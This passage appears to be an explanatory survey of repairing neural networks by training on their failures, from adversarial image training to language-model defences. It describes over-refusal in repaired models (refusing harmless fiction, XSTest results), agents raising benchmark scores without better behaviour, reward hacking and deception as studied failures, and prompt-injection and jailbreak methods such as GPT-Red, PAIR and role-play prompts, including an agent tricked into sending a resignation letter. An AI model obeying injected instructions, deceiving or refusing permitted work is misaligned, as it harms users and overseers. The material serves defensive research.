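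Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks can fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well under attack on new ones. The proof requires good data, well-separated classes and suitably small perturbations. It shows that such networks exist, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues also conclude that some gap between robust performance on training data and on new data is inevitable.

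### Adversarial examples that improve ordinary accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used adversarial examples to try to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs rather than resistance to attacks. They first trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, only on PGD-altered ImageNet images. Its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. When they trained it on altered images and then on ordinary ones, it recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

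They suspected that the problem was a mismatch between the two kinds of image. Many image networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales internal values according to their average and spread in the current batch. If altered and ordinary images produce different internal values, an average over both is wrong for each. Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind its own normalisation and shares all the other weights. For each batch, it does the following:

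1. Attack the ordinary images with PGD, using the normalisation for altered images.
2. Compute the loss on the ordinary images with their normalisation, and on the altered images with theirs.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, engineers discard the normalisation for altered images. The table gives results for EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the main experiments. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 difficult but unaltered photographs, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of photographs while keeping the shapes. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are error scores and lower is better.

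| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary and altered images with shared normalisation | 85.1 | 56.0 | 40.4 | 25.1 |
| AdvProp | 85.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |

AdvProp improved ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points and results on the harder collections by 5 to 7 points. None of these collections contains images altered by PGD, so this is good evidence that training on one kind of change can help with others. Networks often depend heavily on fine texture, which PGD, noise and restyling can all disturb, so AdvProp may help by making them rely more on shape.

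The simple mixture raised B7's ordinary accuracy even without separate normalisation. Separate normalisation mattered more for ResNet-152, an older type of network, where the mixture lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 77.0% and AdvProp raised it to 79.8%. Attack strength also mattered. Xie and colleagues limited changes to 4 out of 255, and their smallest network did best with a limit of 1. Earlier studies had used a limit of 16 and found that adversarial training reduced accuracy.

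These results don't contradict the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe. Xie and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so AdvProp may have improved ordinary accuracy without making the networks robust to PGD. Their experiments also don't show how much of the gain depends on choosing harmful changes. They could have tested this by training on randomly altered images, with separate normalisation for those images.

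AdvProp also needs much more computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the five-step version takes seven times as much computation as the paper's own method. Shortening AdvProp to 15 epochs to stay within the same compute budget reduced its accuracy to 66.8%. An engineer with a fixed compute budget might therefore do better with ordinary augmentation, though the largest networks gained more from AdvProp than from the standard augmentation that Xie and colleagues tried.

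### From simulated failures to real photographs

The car detector in the earlier experiments performed better on computer-generated road scenes after retraining, but the researchers never tested it on real roads. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) tested transfer from simulated to real scenes in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*. Their tool, DESIGNATE, searches for failures of a network that labels each pixel of a street photograph with a category such as car, road or building.

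DESIGNATE places a virtual car in a simulator, which produces a map of what each pixel should show. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on real street photographs, turns the map into a realistic picture, and the map also provides the correct labels. A genetic search then looks for positions and viewing directions that give low accuracy and differ from those already found.

A GAN can leave out a car that is on the map, which makes the label wrong. The researchers detected this using the network itself, which normally does better on realistic pictures than on simulator pictures. They discarded a scene if the network did much worse on the realistic version than on the simulated one. This removes many bad labels, but it probably also removes some genuine failures that appear only in realistic pictures.

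To repair the network, they added up to 900 generated images to the 2,975 training photographs in Cityscapes, a collection from 50 European cities, and trained for 100 epochs. They tested the repaired network on 500 other Cityscapes photographs. They also repaired a network that identifies rocks, sand and other terrain in images of Mars, and tested it on 966 real images. Each score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between predicted and true pixels. The street scores count only car pixels, while the Mars scores average over all types of terrain.

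| Training | Streets, median | Streets, average | Mars, median | Mars, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 100 more epochs on the original photographs | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Random realistic images | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Failures found without a reward for variety | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Failures found with simulator pictures only | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
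| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Failures from a simulator can therefore help with real photographs. The improvement was largest on the hardest street images. The original network scored 0 on at least 5% of the street images, as did the networks repaired with every other method. After repair with DESIGNATE, the 5th-percentile score was 0.34.

The DESIGNATE study compared its chosen images with random ones, a control that the car-detector study lacked. Training on the chosen images raised the street average by 0.08 more than training on random images from the same simulator and GAN. Failures found without a reward for variety were only slightly better than random images, so difficulty alone explains little of this difference. The best results came from failures that also differed from one another, which supports the idea that a repair should cover many kinds of error.

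Realism probably matters most when a simulator's pictures look very different from real ones. On streets, DeepJanus, the generator that also altered handwritten digits, had a median of 0.87 with simulator pictures and 0.86 with a GAN. On Mars, where the simulator was cruder, DESIGNATE without the GAN did slightly worse on average than the original network. Attaoui and colleagues recommend always adding a GAN to the simulator, but the street result makes the case for that less clear than they suggest.

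The researchers also conclude that changing only the weather in photographs is less effective. They tested this with TACTIC, a tool that adds rain, snow or darkness, and its median of 0.84 was no better than that of longer training. However, many of TACTIC's rain and daytime snow pictures had no visible cars although their labels still marked cars, so the poor result may come from bad labels. TACTIC also made its pictures from photographs in the test set, which should have given it an advantage.

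None of these tests measures performance in new conditions. The real test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, and the GAN had learned to imitate those collections. To find out whether the repair works elsewhere, researchers would need to test the network on street photographs from a different collection, preferably taken with other cameras and in other weather.

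In the Mars results, the median score rose after repair with DESIGNATE, but fewer images had very good scores. The best quarter of the test images scored at least 0.77 before the repair and at least 0.69 after it. Longer training on the original photographs alone lowered that threshold even more, to 0.63, so the loss probably came from the retraining procedure and not from the added failures.

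## Do repaired language models withstand failures absent from training?

Researchers can limit an attack on an image model to tiny changes in colour values, but language has no equally clear set of allowed changes. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact. Words also can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so PGD does not apply directly. Instead, researchers often have another language model rewrite a harmful request until the target model answers it.

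Researchers also need a way to decide whether an attack worked. A chatbot may answer a different question or give advice too vague to use, and counting refusals would treat both as successful attacks. Most researchers leave the decision to another language model, the judge. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge's scores for 100 answers with scores from three people. The correlation was 0.84, but all three people had co-written the paper, and two of the three pairs agreed only moderately. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacker and judge were used.

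### People looking for failures

Before automated attackers became common, researchers paid people to find failures. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors wrote passages that the classifier wrongly accepted, some with a tool that helped them alter the text, and the researchers then trained the classifier on these failures.

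After training, the contractors needed 44 minutes to find a new failure without the tool, up from 20, and 26 minutes with it, up from 13. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. As with the car detector, a renewed search took longer but still found failures. The improvement applied to the kinds of attack used in training. Even with those attacks, a contractor could still find a failure in 44 minutes, which is little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.

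### An automated attacker at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop with a model in place of the contractors. Atlas is a web browser in which a language model can read pages, click and type for the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI's loop works as follows:

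1. An attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would react, including its reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that still succeed.
5. It uses the same attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

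The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's own human testing or in outside reports. In one case, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation letter. OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users but published no success rates from before or after the repair, so its account doesn't show how much the retraining helped. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

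Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported figures for a stronger attacker. GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defender models. It earned a reward for each successful attack, while the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. This last step is close to the min-max objective of adversarial training, except that GPT-Red's weights were fixed by then.

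GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections in test environments that OpenAI had kept out of training. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for such attacks, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

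The 0.05% success rate is an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. More importantly, GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. The low rate shows that its resistance extends to new environments, but it doesn't show whether the model would resist an attacker that attacks differently.

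OpenAI has better evidence that GPT-Red is a demanding opponent. In OpenAI's copy of a published contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also took control of a vending machine built by the company Andon Labs and run by a language model, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red had not trained against either target.

OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, including the comparison with people and the attack on another company's product. It also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and that its added resistance did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either claim. An outside check would need testers who choose their own attacks and also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

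### Does it matter where the attacks come from?

The CHASE experiment tests attacks of kinds absent from training. Markasserithodi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model learns more from attacks discovered by reinforcement learning than from attacks made by an existing method. They gave their attacker model no examples of jailbreaks, only an instruction to rewrite a harmful request without losing its purpose. Its reward was

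$$R = S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The first factor in the attacker's reward is zero if the target model refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. The second is the judge's estimate of how well the answer serves the original request. This second factor constrains the attacker roughly as a perturbation set would, because an attacker that turns a harmful request into a harmless one will get an answer but almost no reward.

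The researchers collected about 800 rewrites that worked on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and repaired the model in two stages. The first used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with the same kind of training signal as LoopTool's. The signal was weak at first because the original model complied with nearly every rewrite. After the first stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites. In the second stage, they fine-tuned it on its best refusals and on helpful answers to ordinary questions.

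They then tried five attack methods that were not used in training. The table averages the results over two sets of 100 harmful requests. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, and a refusal scores 0.

| Type of attack | Not refused, before | Not refused, after | Harm score, before | Harm score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 90.5% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Branching search over rewrites (TAP) | 64.5% | 41.5% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
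| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 70.5% | 32% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 82.5% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Translation into less common languages | 27% | 27% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The average harm score on unfamiliar attacks fell by 43%, but the repaired model still failed to refuse almost half of them. PAIR and TAP revise their requests in response to the model's answers, so they search for new attacks that work on the repaired model. The repair helped considerably against TAP but added few refusals against PAIR. PAIR attacks carried over from other models, however, had a 0% success rate on a standard benchmark. A different judge scored that benchmark, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap fits the pattern seen with images, where a repair also looked much stronger against stored attacks than against new ones.

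These results come from a single cycle of attack and repair, so the method is closer to error-driven augmentation than to adversarial training. The reduction in the average harm score grew with more cycles, reaching 76% by the third.

To test whether the source of the attacks mattered, the researchers repeated the repair with stored PAIR attacks instead of their own attacker's rewrites. The resulting model resisted PAIR well but did worse on the other attacks, and its average harm score fell by only 28.6%. That average includes PAIR, which this model had trained on, so the difference on unfamiliar attacks is larger than the difference in averages.

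Markasserithodi and colleagues believe their experiment is the first to show that attacks discovered by reinforcement learning give broader protection than fixed templates. The claim is too broad, because the experiment compared reinforcement learning with PAIR, in which a language model writes and revises each attack. It did not test a varied collection of handwritten attacks.

Defenders trained against learned attackers also existed before CHASE. Self-RedTeam, which uses reinforcement learning to train one model to play both attacker and defender, appeared in 2025, as did its results on outside collections of attacks. The CHASE paper's review of related work doesn't mention it. The new part may be the control, which keeps the repair procedure the same and changes only the source of the attacks.

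### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker that discovers its own strategies may find only a few. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used GRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, but alternated between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps. They trained the attacker alone first, because a defender that starts against a weak attacker wins too easily to learn much. Their defender was Qwen2.5-7B, another open model.

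The table shows the percentage of attacks from four outside collections that succeeded against each model, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the XSTest test that each model answered. DAN consists of handwritten prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. AdvGame is another method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
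|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| GRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| GRPO, larger attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

Training against the larger attacker cut success rates on all four collections, but about a quarter of the DAN attacks still worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this was because their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings during training, despite two techniques meant to keep its output varied. The CHASE model was similarly weak against handwritten role-play attacks, which succeeded 27.8% of the time. Adding such attacks to the training data would be an easy remedy in both cases.

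Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare learned attacks with fixed ones, so their experiment neither confirms nor refutes the CHASE result. It suggests, however, that the variety of the attacks matters more than whether reinforcement learning produced them. Their comparison with other methods is less direct than it looks in the table, because they copied the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper instead of rerunning the tests.

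### Harmless requests that the repaired model refuses

Over-refusal is the language model's counterpart to a loss of clean accuracy, and the measured amount depends strongly on the choice of harmless requests.

The repaired CHASE model refused none of 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca collection, but the helpful answers in its training data came from the same collection. The refusal test in Rapid Response had the same problem. XSTest is harder because its 250 harmless requests look superficially like harmful ones, and the repaired model answered only 44.4% of them. Each row below covers 25 requests.

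| Type of harmless request | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 44% |
| Real discrimination against an invented group | 40% |
| Violent wording with a harmless target | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
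| Harmless settings such as games and fiction | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional requests is an acceptable drawback because jailbreaks are so often framed as fiction, and they also describe it as a strength of the method. A simpler explanation is that the model learned the shortcut of refusing fiction because most of the fictional requests in its training data were probably attacks. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in reasoning.

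The defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against the larger attacker answered 93.6% of XSTest, two points less than before this training. They mixed harmless requests into every batch of the defender's training and rewarded useful answers, whereas the CHASE team left harmless requests out of the reinforcement learning stage. The two teams used different models, so this may not be the only reason for the gap between their results. However, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

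### Ten repairs designed by AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways a language model can fail, including flattery, deception, made-up claims and leaks of private information. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design repairs for open models with two to seven billion weights. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks would be used to score each repair but never saw the test questions. For each attempt, they could train a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

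Most attempts used generated training data. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 94% used examples made from templates or simple programs, 88% used public datasets, and 74% used the target model's own answers. These shares cover every attempt, so they don't establish what each of the ten selected repairs used. The best repair for deception certainly used generated data. It closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, in the following way:

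1. Ask the model a plain question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with pressure to say something else, or with a false statement planted in the text.
3. Train the model to give its recorded answer anyway, and to correct the false statement.
4. Add matching examples in which the planted statement is true, and train the model to go along with it.

The recorded answer is the label, so nobody has to write one. The fourth step keeps the model from learning to contradict everything it reads. It has the same purpose as adding photographs of speed-limit signs in low sun when repairing a model that misreads stop signs.

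The agents made little progress on flattery by changing the data alone. When Chen and colleagues limited them to ordinary fine-tuning but let them construct any data they liked, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% without that limit. Allowing one extra term in the loss, which compares the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy, raised the result from 4.5% to 18.7%. One use of this term resembles the second term in TRADES, since it penalises a change in the answer when only the user's pressure has changed. The experiment had one run per condition on one small model, but it suggests that error-driven augmentation may be limited by usually changing only the data and not the loss.

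### New benchmarks, new conversations and general ability

Chen and colleagues tested the repairs for each failure on a held-out benchmark, which the agents had never seen. For power seeking and privacy, this was an unused part of a familiar benchmark. For jailbreaks, it was an unfamiliar family of attacks, and for prompt injection, a task in which the model uses tools. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on that failure's held-out benchmark. However, the researchers chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the familiar ones. The deception benchmark, for instance, tests whether models lie under pressure, not whether they follow an instruction to lie.

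Petri, an automated audit, is a more open-ended test. A language model invents a scenario and talks to the repaired model for up to five turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the repair for prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. The repair for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to about 5.7, despite closing most of the gap on the benchmarks. A deception repair from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well in the audit. Beyond a certain point, the agents apparently improved benchmark scores without improving behaviour in new conversations.

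The paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the selected repairs largely preserve general ability. The results section of the blog version omits "largely", but the paper's figures support the qualifier. All ten repairs lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The repair for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, also lowered the school mathematics score by 10 points. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight repairs. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, and the researchers rejected a repair only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, so a repair could do noticeable damage and still pass.

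### When one benchmark guides the repair

The good results on new benchmarks depended on using several benchmarks to choose the repair. When Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it did worse than the original model on a third. They also had three teams of agents work on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

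The jailbreak experiment also showed how much refusals can inflate a safety score. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The same trade-off appeared on larger models. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, using Petri to measure the results. The best repair that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined scale on which 100 would be perfect. The best rejected repair scored 48.0, more than twice as high, and every repair that scored between the two failed the over-refusal check. The best rejected repair raised refusals only modestly, averaging 1.87 on a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals and 10 means refusing plainly harmless requests.

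In a final experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent had chosen the training data by its effect on that audit, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a different test.

### How the repairs did on the later tests

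The table compares the repairs on the second to fifth tests. It omits the first, which measures whether a repaired model succeeds on the failures it was trained on. Atlas is missing because OpenAI published no figures for it.

| Repair | Held-out failures of the same kind | Renewed search | Ordinary and harmless inputs | Attack types absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | No separate result | Failures took about twice as long to find | Passed | No clear evidence |
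| GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red | Passed in new environments | Passed against the same attacker | Claimed without figures | No clear evidence |
| CHASE | No separate result | Clear gain against TAP, little against PAIR | Failed on XSTest and MT-Bench | Gains on four of five |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Safer answers as training continued | Only during training | Mostly passed | Gains, but a quarter of DAN attacks still worked |
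| Chen and colleagues | Passed for all ten failures | Gains in most audits | Worse at following instructions | Passed for jailbreaks |

The renewed searches differ in strength. Petri generates new conversations, PAIR rewrites its requests, and GPT-Red can adjust its attacks to the model's responses, but none of the three updates its weights against the repaired model. An attacker trained from the start against the finished model would be a harder test. GPT-Red's success against models up to GPT-5.5 shows how much such training can add. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including production models already trained against its predecessors.
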